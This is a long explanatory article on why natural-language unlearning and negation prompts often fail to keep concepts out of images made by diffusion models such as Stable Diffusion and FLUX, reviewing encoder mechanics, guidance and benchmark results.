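# Why natural-language unlearning instructions fail to suppress concepts in text-to-image diffusion models

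## How an image generator reads a prompt, and what it means to suppress a concept

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. It starts with random noise and removes it in small steps, and the prompt influences the resulting picture. Stable Diffusion, Imagen and FLUX are examples.

Most prompts list what the picture should contain, but users may also want to keep something out, such as a lamp, a painter's style, or a real person's face. The thing to be kept out is the *target concept*, and keeping it out of a given image is *suppression*. The obvious method is to write the exclusion into the prompt, but this often fails. In *Get What You Want, Not What You Don't*, Li, van de Weijer and colleagues (2024) gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "a man without glasses" and ran a glasses detector over 1,000 of the resulting images.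 The detection score was 0.819, compared with 0.122 for "a face without glasses", so the result depends heavily on the rest of the prompt.

In machine learning, *unlearning* means making a trained model behave as if it had never learned certain things. An *unlearning instruction* attempts this with only a sentence in the prompt that tells the model to forget something. Whether this can work depends on how the image generator processes that sentence.

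### Why people want to exclude concepts

A user may want to suppress a concept for a trivial reason, such as disliking the glasses, or for a legal or moral one. Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* lists several misuses of the model, including impersonating people without their consent, showing sexual content to people who have not agreed to see it, and sharing copyrighted material in breach of its licence. The model can produce such things because its developers trained it on subsets of LAION, a very large collection of captioned images from the web. The card warns that LAION contains adult material and that the model needs additional safety mechanisms before anyone uses it in a product.

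One such mechanism, a safety checker that ships with the model, compares each finished image with a fixed, hidden list of unsafe concepts. It doesn't protect a living painter who objects to imitations or a private person whose face is in the training data, because neither is on the list.

Cleaning the data and training again would be the thorough remedy. According to the same card, training the first generation of Stable Diffusion took 150,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. Adjusting the finished model's weights takes much less computing, but it still requires some skill and access to the weights, which users of a commercial service don't have.

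An instruction in the prompt needs none of this. Anyone can write one in a few words and undo it by deleting them. Earlier work on large language models had reported that text supplied at the time of use could change a model's behaviour without retraining. Building on this idea, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked in *Why Instruction-Based Unlearning Fails in Diffusion Models?* whether the same would hold for image generators.

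### From words to vectors

Much of the research on this question uses Stable Diffusion v1.5, an old open-weights model. Its parameters are public, so anyone can measure and change its internals, and its design is simple enough to follow from end to end. It has three trained parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers; a U-Net, the image network that removes the noise; and an autoencoder, which converts between pixels and a compressed form of the image.

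A tokenizer first splits the prompt "a man without glasses" into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of about 49,000 words and word fragments. All four words are common, and each becomes one token. The encoder accepts exactly 77 tokens, so the software puts a start token in front and fills the remaining places with end-of-text tokens, called *padding tokens*. Li and colleagues give the number of padding tokens as $76-|p|$ for a prompt of $|p|$ tokens, which is 72 here.

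The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. Calvin University's *Stable Diffusion Deep Dive*, a notebook that runs the closely related v1.4 line by line, shows the encoder's steps. Each token has its own list of 768 numbers, and so does each of the 77 positions. The encoder adds each token's list to the list for its position, then passes the sums through a transformer, a network in which tokens exchange information. The output is 77 vectors of 768 numbers each. This 77 × 768 grid, called the *text embedding*, is all that the image network receives from the prompt.

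CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), uses the vector at the end-of-text token as a summary of the whole caption when comparing it with a picture. Stable Diffusion uses the full grid of token vectors instead.

A *causal mask* in CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This is central to the analysis in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024). Because of the mask, the vector for "man" is identical in "a man without glasses" and "a man with glasses", since the prompts differ only after that word. The vector for "glasses" can in principle reflect "without", which comes before it. In "a man, glasses removed", the vector for "glasses" cannot reflect the removal because "removed" comes later.

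The padding tokens come last and can draw on the entire prompt. Language models normally mask padding so that it has no effect, but Yu and colleagues point out that CLIP's encoder doesn't, so the padding vectors take in the prompt's content. Studies disagree on how much these vectors affect the image. When Yu and colleagues blanked out the word vectors and regenerated the pictures, the images changed a great deal, but blanking an equal number of padding vectors changed almost nothing. In contrast, *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) swapped the end-of-text vectors of two prompts, such as "a blue bird" and "a brown chair", and found that the object in the picture followed those vectors rather than the words. *Padding Tone* (2025) replaced the padding vectors of 500 prompts with neutral ones from a prompt made only of padding, and found that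 Stable Diffusion 2 produced essentially the same pictures.

These results can be partly reconciled because the experiments test different things. Blanking or neutralising a vector tests whether the image network needs it, and the network can do without one source of content when words and padding carry the same content. Swapping vectors gives the network two different contents and tests which has more influence on the image. The models also differ. *Padding Tone* did not test v1.5, and it treats CLIP's end-of-text token as a special case. In either case, the redundancy makes suppression harder, because the word "glasses" leaves traces in up to 73 of the 77 vectors, counting its own and those of the padding.

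The encoder is also frozen. Rombach and Esser, who developed Stable Diffusion, used CLIP's text encoder unchanged and trained only the image network on its output. This training therefore did not change how the encoder handles the word "without".

### From noise to picture

A 512 × 512 image with three colour channels consists of 786,432 numbers. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, reduced the computation needed by running diffusion on a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder compresses the image into a *latent*, a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, which is 48 times smaller.

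Generation starts with a latent of random noise. At each step the U-Net receives the current latent $z_t$, the step number $t$ and the text embedding $c$, and predicts the noise in the latent. A scheduler removes part of that noise and passes the result to the next step. After 30 to 50 steps the autoencoder's decoder converts the latent into pixels.

The U-Net learned this from captioned images. During training the developers added a known amount of noise $\epsilon$ to each image's latent and adjusted the network to minimise

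$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right],$$

the average squared gap between the true noise and the predicted noise $\epsilon_\theta$. Nothing in this objective rewards carrying out an instruction. The network learned which pictures go with which captions, and captions mostly name what is there. They don't even do that reliably: Li and colleagues note that many training photographs of men show glasses which the caption leaves out.

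The text enters the U-Net through *cross-attention*, the operation by which each region of the image draws information from each prompt token. The U-Net handles the image at several resolutions, from coarse to fine, and as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes, it has cross-attention layers at more than one of them. In the formula of Rombach and colleagues,

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V .$$

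The network computes the queries $Q$ from the image, one for each region, and the keys $K$ and values $V$ from the text embedding, one of each for every token. A region's query $q$ has a dot product with each key $k_i$, which scores how well that token fits that region. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the vectors, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax then converts the scores into weights:

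$$A(q,i)=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j=1}^{77}\exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})} .$$

The region receives the weighted average of the values, $\sum_i A(q,i)\,v_i$. With only two tokens and scaled scores of 2 and 0, the weights would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

For every region, the weights over all 77 tokens are positive and sum to one. In the region around the eyes, the weight on "glasses" can fall only if the weights on other tokens rise, and it can never become negative, so the weights can't subtract a token. For "without" to have its ordinary meaning, it has to work in some other way. The text encoder might change the vector for "glasses" so that it no longer produces glasses, or the value vector for "without" might cancel them in the image, since value vectors, unlike weights, can point in any direction. The architecture permits both, but whether training produced either is an empirical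 question.

In Stable Diffusion v1.5 the text embedding also stays fixed. Every cross-attention layer uses the same 77 vectors at every step, so if the encoder gets the negation wrong, nothing later revises those vectors. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* found that denoising settles the overall shapes before the details, and that the prompt has most of its effect during the early stage.

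### The guidance scale

A U-Net that follows its training alone tends to produce pictures that match the prompt only loosely. Nearly all systems of this type therefore add *classifier-free guidance*, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced. At each step the network makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one without it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

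$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $s$ is the *guidance scale*. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule as $(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)$, with $s=1+w$.) At $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. At $s=1$ the sampler uses the prediction with the prompt unchanged. Above 1, it moves the prediction further in the direction the prompt shifted it. The Calvin University notebook sets $s$ to 7.5, a common choice. Higher values give cleaner images but less variety among them.

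The same U-Net can make both predictions because the developers removed the caption from 10% of the training examples, which taught it to work without one.

Guidance multiplies whatever difference the prompt makes to the prediction, regardless of what the user intended. If "a man without glasses" moves the prediction slightly towards glasses, compared with an empty prompt, then at a scale of 7.5 the sampler moves seven and a half times as far. A small error in how the network handles "without" can therefore become a large error in the picture. If the phrase instead moved the prediction slightly away from glasses, guidance would help to keep them out.

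### How newer models differ

Later models changed both the text encoder and the image network. *SDXL* (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023) kept the U-Net but made it three times larger and added a second text encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, as *Padding Tone* describes, replace the U-Net with a *diffusion transformer* and add T5, an encoder trained only on text, to the encoders from CLIP. Other systems take their text vectors from a full language model such as LLaMA. An encoder that has learned from ordinary prose, where "not" changes the meaning of what follows, might handle "without" better, but only tests can show whether it does.

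The diffusion transformers in these two models also treat the encoded prompt differently. They place text tokens and image regions in one sequence and let all of them draw on each other:

$$A=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_{txt},Q_{img}]\,[K_{txt},K_{img}]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right).$$

The weights still sum to one, now over words and image regions together. But the text vectors no longer stay fixed, because each layer updates them along with the image. *Padding Tone* shows, for example, that FLUX's padding vectors leave the text encoder with hardly any content, then take up visual information about the scene as the image forms. A measurement at the text encoder's output therefore covers everything the image network receives from the prompt in v1.5, but only the starting values of the text vectors in FLUX.

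### Where a concept can remain

"The model forgot van Gogh" could mean several things, because the concept can remain intact in the weights, the encoded prompt, or the image.

A model's weights are the parameters it stores after training. If they can produce van Gogh's brushwork for some prompt, the concept is still in the model. Removing it requires changing the weights, which is called *concept erasure*. A prompt never changes the weights, so however many times users tell the model to forget van Gogh, the next user who asks for a van Gogh will still get one. An unlearning instruction therefore can't erase a concept. At most, it can suppress the concept in the image generated from that prompt.

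That leaves the encoded prompt and the image as open questions. Suppression succeeds in the encoded prompt if the text embedding leads the image network to draw a man with bare eyes. Traces of glasses in the embedding are not by themselves a failure, because an encoder that captured the meaning of "a man without glasses" perfectly would still have to represent glasses somehow. Otherwise, its output would be the same as for "a man". Measuring the encoder alone can show that the instruction changed the embedding little, but finding out whether it changed enough requires looking at the images.

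An image can also contain a concept that was never in the prompt. Li and colleagues found that the plain prompt "a man" often produces glasses too, which they attribute partly to unlabelled glasses in the training photographs. In that case, the glasses come from the model's weights. A perfect encoding of "without" would also have to overcome this tendency, and an encoder that simply dropped the word "glasses" would leave it in place.

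### Three ways of asking

Users have three kinds of input for keeping something out, and the names are confusingly alike.

| Kind of input | In the prompt | In a separate field |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning instruction | "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh", followed by a request for a picture of him | nothing |
| Negated prompt | "a man without glasses" | nothing |
| Negative prompt | "a man" | "glasses" |

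A *negative prompt* is a second input that names only the unwanted thing, such as "glasses". It replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so that the sampler steers away from what it names. The word "glasses" keeps its ordinary meaning, and the exclusion comes from the formula's arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on how the model handles words like "without".

Unlearning instructions and *negated prompts* have no such mechanism. Both pass through the text encoder as ordinary words, share 77 positions with the rest of the prompt, and enter the guidance formula on the side that the sampler moves towards. Both must name the target concept to exclude it.

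A negated description still differs from an instruction to forget. "A man without glasses" describes a possible photograph and could have been written as a caption. "Please forget anything about Vincent van Gogh" is a request to a reader who can act on it. It describes no picture, and the captions used to train a network would rarely include anything like it. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested also contains a conflict, because it then asks for a picture of van Gogh. They would have counted an image as a success if it avoided the painter's recognisable features, or at least departed from them. But a picture of van Gogh does fit the second half of the prompt, which makes this a harsher test than "a man without glasses", which has one consistent reading.

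## Experiments that tell the generator to forget a concept

Zhang and colleagues cite in-context unlearning as their precedent from language models, and they describe it as changing a model's behaviour "through simple natural language instructions". But the method shows the model examples with altered labels and never instructs it to forget, so its success gives little reason to expect that any model would follow the instruction "forget van Gogh". Later experiments did give language models such an instruction, with mixed results.

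### Altered examples in place of a command

Rules such as the right to be forgotten let people withdraw permission to use their data even after a company has trained a model on it. In *In-Context Unlearning*, Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023) wanted a way to honour these deletion requests without changing the model's weights.

They first fine-tuned language models, which means that they continued the models' training on a smaller, specialised set of data. Each set held 25,000 texts, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. To make a model behave as if it had never seen one of these reviews, they built a prompt in three steps:

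1. Put the review at the start, with a false label in place of the true one.
2. Add two, four or six other training reviews with their correct labels.
3. Add the text to classify, and let the model predict its label.

This prompt lowers the model's confidence in the review's true label by giving the review a false one, without any instruction to forget. Ideally, confidence falls to where it would be if the review had never been in the training data. The correctly labelled reviews keep it from falling too far, as it tended to when the prompt included only two of them.

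To check the result, Pawelczyk and colleagues used a statistical attack that tries to tell an unlearned example from one that the model never trained on. It looks at the model's loss $\ell$ on the example, which measures how badly the model predicts the true label. For a single example, the attack computes

$$\hat{\Lambda}=\frac{p_{\text{unlearned}}(\ell)}{p_{\text{never trained}}(\ell)},$$

which compares how likely that loss is in the two cases. If unlearning is perfect, the ratio carries no information, and an attack that raises false alarms 1% of the time will also catch only 1% of the unlearned examples. On a question-answering dataset, the attack caught 2.5% without unlearning and 1.4% after the prompt had unlearned ten examples. Over the same change, the model's test accuracy fell from 72% to 60%.

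The altered label accounted for most of the effect. When Pawelczyk and colleagues left the label correct, or relabelled a different review, the attack was more successful.

This method has no obvious counterpart in an image generator like Stable Diffusion v1.5, which takes a single short prompt with no room for worked examples of prompts and pictures. Image generation is also open-ended, and Pawelczyk and colleagues did not settle whether their method would work for open-ended generation.

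### Commands to forget

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) later tested an actual command in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They began each prompt by telling the model that it was "supposed to unlearn about the book series Harry Potter" and should answer as if it had never known the books. They then asked 300 questions about the series, and GPT-4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 for familiarity with the books.

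The command cut the score of Llama-2 7B, a small open-weights model, by about half. Larger Llama-2 models followed it better, and GPT-4 followed it best. With the command alone, GPT-4 showed less familiarity with the books than versions of Llama-2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget them. But the command also hurt performance on unrelated tasks. Llama-2 7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, fell from 58% to 19% when the Harry Potter command came before each question.

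Thaker and colleagues tested a similar command on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The benchmark's developers had fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 4,000 questions and answers, and the resulting model could mostly recite the answers word for word. Telling it to unlearn an author did not change its responses. Thaker's team concluded that such commands suit broad topics and more capable models.

Another possible explanation is that heavy training on fixed question-answer pairs had made the model less likely to follow instructions. If so, the TOFU model is a closer parallel than GPT-4 to an image generator, which also learns from fixed pairs.

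Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) reported in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* that a plain instruction to disregard a fact scored 0% on three language models. However, they counted an answer as forgetting only if the model output the word "forgot". The same prompt also scored 0% on questions about other facts, which the models should have answered normally. The zeros therefore probably reflect the required format at least as much as any failure to suppress knowledge.

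Takashiro and colleagues got their main result by fine-tuning the models to answer "forgot" whenever the prompt marked the relevant fact for forgetting. Llama-2 7B then answered "forgot" to 85% of the questions it should have refused, and still answered 80% of the others correctly. When they looked inside the fine-tuned models, they found that the correct answer formed in the middle layers and persisted until the last one, where "forgot" replaced it. They describe this as pretending to forget. That may be good enough for a user who only wants a fact kept out of the answer.

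### Suppressing an answer without suppressing its effects

If a language model could forget on command how past events turned out, researchers could test its forecasting on those events instead of waiting years for new ones. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such commands in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* They told models that their memory ended in a certain year and that they must assume they had never learned anything later.

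The results depended on how directly a question involved the forbidden knowledge. Some questions asked for a fact that had changed, such as who the US president is. Others asked what a word meant before it took on a new sense, such as "TikTok" in 2010. The hardest concerned indirect consequences. For example, a model with a cutoff of 2018 should place the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff. Three conventional models succeeded on about 82.5% of the questions about facts, 70.0% of those about words, and only 19.2% of those about consequences.

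Gao and colleagues also tried two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The table gives success rates for the first of their two prompts.

| Model | Changed facts | Word meanings | Indirect consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82% | 58% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 75% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84% | 67% | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 (reasoning) | 90% | 57% | 48% |

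The reasoning models did much better on questions about consequences. But Gao and colleagues counted an answer to these questions as a success whenever the command changed it, and a model can change its answer without losing any knowledge. A model that retains its knowledge of the pandemic can still infer that a person in 2018 would have said 2020.

These percentages also vary with the choice of questions. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, gave GPT-4o the same command and scored it by the same criterion on questions about consequences. They measured 57%, compared with Gao and colleagues' 14%. They kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without the command, which may explain part of the difference.

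They then tried to make the model follow the command more reliably. Before answering, the model had to restate its cutoff in one short sentence and recall a relevant fact from before that date. These two steps raised GPT-4o's rate of giving the correct pre-cutoff answer from 51% to 66%. In another test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever happened, with the cutoff set at the year of the event or up to nine years before. It correctly denied them 72% of the time with the plain command and about 90% with the two added steps. The model had dated all these events correctly beforehand, so the remaining errors weren't due to not knowing when they happened.

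The most careful test compared pretended ignorance with real ignorance. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models forecasting questions about events that they could have read about in training, and others about events too recent for any of them. They told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If this worked, the models would forecast both groups of events about equally well. The score for a forecast of probability $p$ was

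$$B=(p-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better and a constant guess of 0.5 gives 0.25.

Without the command, the models did far better on events they could have read about than on more recent ones. The command removed 48% of this advantage. Because the recent questions might have been harder, Li, Wang and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended earlier, scored 0.204 (lower is better). GPT-5.1 did slightly better on events that were new to both, so general ability doesn't explain the difference.

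More than 98% of the models' written reasoning contained no reference to later events, yet the forbidden knowledge of those events still improved their forecasts. Similarly, an instruction to an image model might remove van Gogh's face from a portrait but leave his brushwork.

Some systems get better results by adding other components around the instruction. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, had a language model summarise the material to forget into short rules that describe forbidden topics. When a question is close to one of these topics, the system gives the model the relevant rules and refuses to answer if the question matches one. In one version, the model judges the match and drafts an answer in a single pass, and the system discards the draft if there is a match. This cut Qwen3-14B's accuracy on a hazardous biology benchmark from 80% to 29%, while its accuracy on a general knowledge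 test fell only from 75% to 73%. Pan and Wang state that the knowledge stays in the weights. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) similarly describes prompt-level methods as giving up strong guarantees of forgetting in return for efficiency and easy reversal.

In most of these successes, the language model refuses, claims not to know, or picks another answer. A text-to-image diffusion model on its own can't refuse, because denoising always produces an image, so it can comply only by drawing something else.

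### The test on generated images

Zhang and colleagues told the generator to forget a concept, then asked for a picture of it: "Please forget anything about X. Please help me generate a picture of X." X could be an object, a person or a visual style. In their main example, Vincent van Gogh, the pictures still showed the painter or his distinctive brushwork and colours. They report similar behaviour across several models and wordings, but they provide only example pictures, without success rates.

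They also measured the effect with CLIP. Besides the unlearning prompt, they used a baseline prompt without the instruction, a negation prompt, and a repeat control that restated the concept without a command to forget it. They don't give the wording of the negation prompt. For each concept, they generated eight images with each type of prompt and computed the CLIP similarity between each image and a short text naming the concept, such as "a photo of X".

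The change for a concept $c$ is then

$$\Delta_c=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos(u_{c,i},a_c)-\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos(b_{c,i},a_c),$$

where $a_c$ is the CLIP vector of the short text, and $u_{c,i}$ and $b_{c,i}$ are the vectors of the images from the unlearning prompt and the baseline prompt. A successful instruction would make $\Delta_c$ clearly negative.

The score fell for 60% of the concepts, with a median change of −0.0017. The mean change was closer to zero, at −0.00061, so rises for some concepts must have offset part of the falls for others. Neither the unlearning prompt nor the negation prompt lowered the scores consistently, although the unlearning instruction had slightly reduced the similarity between the encoded prompt and the concept.

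The repeat control matters because the unlearning prompt names the concept twice, and the second mention might strengthen the concept in the picture and hide a weak effect of "forget". In that case, the repeat control would have produced higher scores than the unlearning prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable, which counts against a hidden effect. However, they give the size of the change only against the baseline, so it's hard to say how small a hidden effect would have to be.

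### How much the scores can establish

Zhang and colleagues don't say how many concepts the image test covered or which generator produced the pictures. Their analysis of the text encoder used ten concepts. If the image test used the same ten, the score fell for six of them. Suppose that the instruction did nothing, so that each concept was equally likely to go up or down. The probability of six or more falls would be

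$$\sum_{k=6}^{10}\binom{10}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{10}=\frac{386}{1024}\approx 0.38 .$$

The fact that the score fell for six of the ten concepts is therefore no evidence that the instruction works, and only weak evidence that it doesn't. If the instruction lowered the score for 80% of all concepts, a sample of ten would still show six or fewer falls about one time in eight.

The size of the change is more informative than the count, but it is hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues didn't report the score for pictures that definitely lack the concept, such as portraits of other men. That score would show how far $\Delta_c$ falls when suppression is complete, and therefore what fraction of complete suppression the reported change of −0.0006 represents. The change is tiny on the full cosine similarity scale, from −1 to 1, but pictures with and without a concept may occupy only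 a narrow part of that scale. Even so, the change is probably small on any reasonable comparison.

An average over eight pictures can also hide occasional successes. If the instruction removed the concept from one picture in eight and left the others unchanged, the average would move by only an eighth of the full effect. That would still help users who can generate several pictures and keep the one without the concept. Counting the pictures that still show the concept would have revealed these successes.

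CLIP similarity also reduces everything in a picture to a single number. A photorealistic portrait of van Gogh and a wheat field in his style both relate to his name, but a user who objects to imitations of his style cares only about the wheat field. If the instruction changed the style and kept the face, the score might hardly change. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measures may miss some visual and semantic aspects of a concept.

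They also acknowledge that they tested few concepts, prompts and models, and that their conclusions may not carry over to generators that process text in a fundamentally different way from the CLIP-based systems they studied. This second limit applies to many newer generators, which no longer rely on CLIP alone. The paper nonetheless concludes that there is a "fundamental limitation of prompt-level control in diffusion models", which is much broader than its evidence. The evidence shows only that telling a CLIP-based generator to forget a concept and then asking for it did not dependably suppress the concept in the cases tested.

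### A request that contradicts itself

The prompt contains a ban on van Gogh followed by a request for him, so it's unclear what a generator that follows instructions should draw. One human illustrator might take the second sentence as a change of mind and paint van Gogh, while another might treat the first as a lasting rule and paint someone else. Many would ask what the client meant, which this kind of image generator can't do.

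The Harry Potter experiment had a similar conflict, because its instruction to unlearn the books was followed by questions about them. The model could satisfy both by answering like someone who had never heard of Harry Potter. The equivalent for images would be a picture from a generator that had never seen van Gogh or his paintings. Given an unfamiliar name that begins with "Vincent", that generator would probably draw a man in no particular style.

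Such a picture would satisfy both sentences, so the prompt can be obeyed. But the generator would have to infer from the name that the picture should show a man, while ignoring everything else it has learned about that name. Even a system that understood "forget" might reasonably give more weight to the direct request that follows.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ambiguity did not cause the failure, because rephrasing or reinforcing the instruction did not help either. This argument works only if the new wording removes the conflict between the instruction to forget and the request that follows it. Adding emphasis, as in "You must completely forget van Gogh", does not remove the conflict if the prompt still asks for his picture.

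One of Zhang and colleagues' rewritten prompts doesn't request the forbidden concept. It asks for an image "that does not rely on any information, style, or visual attributes associated with" van Gogh, and a second version names Mickey Mouse. Almost any picture would comply, yet SDXL's pictures still tended towards the forbidden concept. This suggests that the contradiction between requesting a concept and forbidding it isn't the whole explanation.

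The rewritten prompt has a different weakness because it gives the generator nothing else to draw. "Information", "style" and "visual attributes" describe no particular scene, so the painter's name is the only concrete subject in the sentence, and a generator trained on captions will use it. In practice, people who want to avoid a style usually have another subject in mind, which would compete with the forbidden name for influence over the picture.

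The evidence from these prompts is also limited. Zhang and colleagues show example pictures from a public website that runs SDXL but report no scores, success rates or sampling settings, so readers can't tell whether the concept appeared nearly every time or only in the pictures chosen for the paper.

A cleaner test would give the generator a subject to depict and compare results with and without the exclusion. One prompt could ask for "a village street at night", and another for the same street "without any trace of van Gogh's style". Judges who didn't know which prompt had produced each picture could then count how often the style appeared. If it appeared more often with the exclusion, naming van Gogh would have made his style more likely. If it appeared equally often, the exclusion would have had no effect, and if less often, it would have worked at least in part. The first prompt would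 also show how often the style appears when van Gogh isn't mentioned, which can't be measured with the prompts used by Zhang and colleagues.

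## Larger tests of prompts that say "no", "not" or "without"

Zhang and colleagues' test of "forget" instructions was small, and most of its prompts included a request for the same thing they forbade. Tests of negated prompts avoid both problems. Researchers have now run thousands of these prompts, and one like "a desk without a lamp" contains a request only for a desk.

A prompt that says "no", "not" or "without" has to name what it excludes, as an unlearning instruction does. If a generator can't leave out a lamp under these easier conditions, we have little reason to expect it to leave out van Gogh's brushwork on command. Success with the lamp would be weaker evidence that the generator can follow an instruction to "forget", because captions hardly ever contain that word.

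To interpret the share of pictures that show a lamp, researchers need to compare it with the share for "a desk", a prompt that doesn't mention one. Comparing it with the share for "a desk with a lamp" is also useful, because that shows whether the word "without" had any effect.

### The pink elephant

People who try not to think of a white bear or a pink elephant tend to think of it more. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024) argued in *Do not think about pink elephant!* that image generators have the same weakness. They gave Stable Diffusion v2.1 prompts that combined an abstract word with an unrelated object to exclude, such as "draw wisdom without shoe". They checked the pictures by hand and found the excluded object in 75.5% of them.

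Adding a dictionary definition of the abstract word to the prompt reduced this rate to 65%, and asking for a different object "instead of" the excluded one reduced it to 52%. Both prompts still named the excluded object, so the improvement probably came from giving the generator more to draw besides that object.

Hwang and colleagues also claimed that naming an object in order to suppress it makes it more likely to appear. Their experiment didn't test this, because every prompt named the object, so they had no rate for prompts that didn't name it to compare with 75.5%. The claim is still plausible, because few pictures of wisdom would include a shoe by chance.

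The comparison with human thought has another weakness. A person who thinks of the white bear has understood the instruction but failed to carry it out, whereas an image generator may never have encoded the instruction in a form that its image network could use. The two failures would need different remedies.

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) summarises another early study, by Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman (2024). In that study, human raters judged pictures generated from a few hundred handwritten prompts about relations, negations and numbers. Negated prompts failed most often.

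### Naming an object compared with saying nothing

*When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (Huang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison needed to test the pink elephant claim. Its benchmark, OverReal, contains 698 prompts that mention something which doesn't belong in the scene, such as the tiger in "as fierce as a tiger". Of these, 200 are negations built from templates, such as "a bath room with sinks and mirrors, no horse anywhere in the scene".

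For the control, they replaced the excluded word with a blank and kept the rest of the prompt, including the "no". They generated new pictures with the same settings and counted how often the object appeared anyway. The table gives the results for the five open-weights models.

| Model | Object named and negated | Object's name blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 34% | 0% |
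| FLUX.1-dev | 43% | 2% |
| OmniGen2 | 51% | 1% |
| Qwen-Image | 64% | 1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 64% | 1% |

The figures in the middle column have margins of error of 11 to 13 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap. For these prompts, naming an object in order to exclude it was much worse than not mentioning it. (Three proprietary systems drew the excluded object in only 2% to 12% of pictures.)

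Labelling errors are an unlikely explanation too. Claude Opus 5, a language model that can read images, judged whether each object was present. Its labels perfectly matched human labels on a held-out set of pictures from negated prompts.

Generating a second picture seldom helped. Huang and colleagues ran each prompt twice on the open-weights models, starting from different random noise. When one picture contained the excluded object, the other contained it 84% of the time. Successful exclusions were equally consistent, so the outcome depended more on the prompt than on the starting noise. A user who reruns "no horse" until the horse disappears may therefore need many attempts.

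Most of the excluded objects in this test were out of place, like the horse in the bathroom, and would almost never have appeared unprompted. The result could be different for an object that fits the scene, like a lamp on a desk. Li and colleagues found that even the plain prompt "a man" often gives a man with glasses, so "without glasses" has a much higher starting rate to reduce.

Van Gogh's style is probably more like the horse than the glasses, because few pictures of a village street would look like his work unless the prompt mentioned him. If styles behave like objects, adding "without any trace of van Gogh's style" to a prompt for a village street would be more likely to introduce the style than to keep it out. OverReal's negated prompts exclude objects, not styles, so they don't test this prediction.

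Huang and colleagues also looked for negations in prompts written by real users. Only 62 of 10,000 prompts qualified, and most of them excluded part of the subject, as in "no nose" or "without laces". The open-weights models drew the excluded thing in 67% to 72% of the resulting pictures. These prompts had no blanked-out versions for comparison, and faces normally have noses and shoes normally have laces, so the failures may come from what the models usually draw, with the wording making little difference.

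The automatic labels also somewhat overstated how often the users' prompts failed. Across all eight systems in the study, the failure rate for these negations was 60% by the automatic labels, and 51% after Huang and colleagues corrected it using a sample one of them had labelled by hand.

### Excluding a property compared with requesting it

The blanked-out prompts show what naming an object does, but not whether "no" has any effect. If asking for the horse would produce one in nearly every picture, then "no" prevented many of them. Measuring this requires pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they request or exclude the same thing.

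Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, built 4,800 prompts that negate properties of objects and relations between them, rather than whole objects. "A red cup" and "a non-red cup" both require a cup, so a generator can't succeed by leaving the cup out. Besides colour, the prompts cover material, direction, distance, relative size and depth. A language model selected combinations that could plausibly occur, because otherwise a generator would satisfy a prompt such as "a cup that is not flying" even if it ignored "not".

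Eleven model configurations generated four pictures for each prompt, 211,200 in total. Detection software located the objects in each picture and checked every statement in the prompt separately. For prompts with a single statement, nine of the eleven configurations did worse when the statement was negated. The table shows the percentage of correct pictures for five of the configurations.

| Model | One positive statement | One negated statement |
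|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 55.2% | 54.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 67.5% | 35.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | 72.8% | 29.0% |
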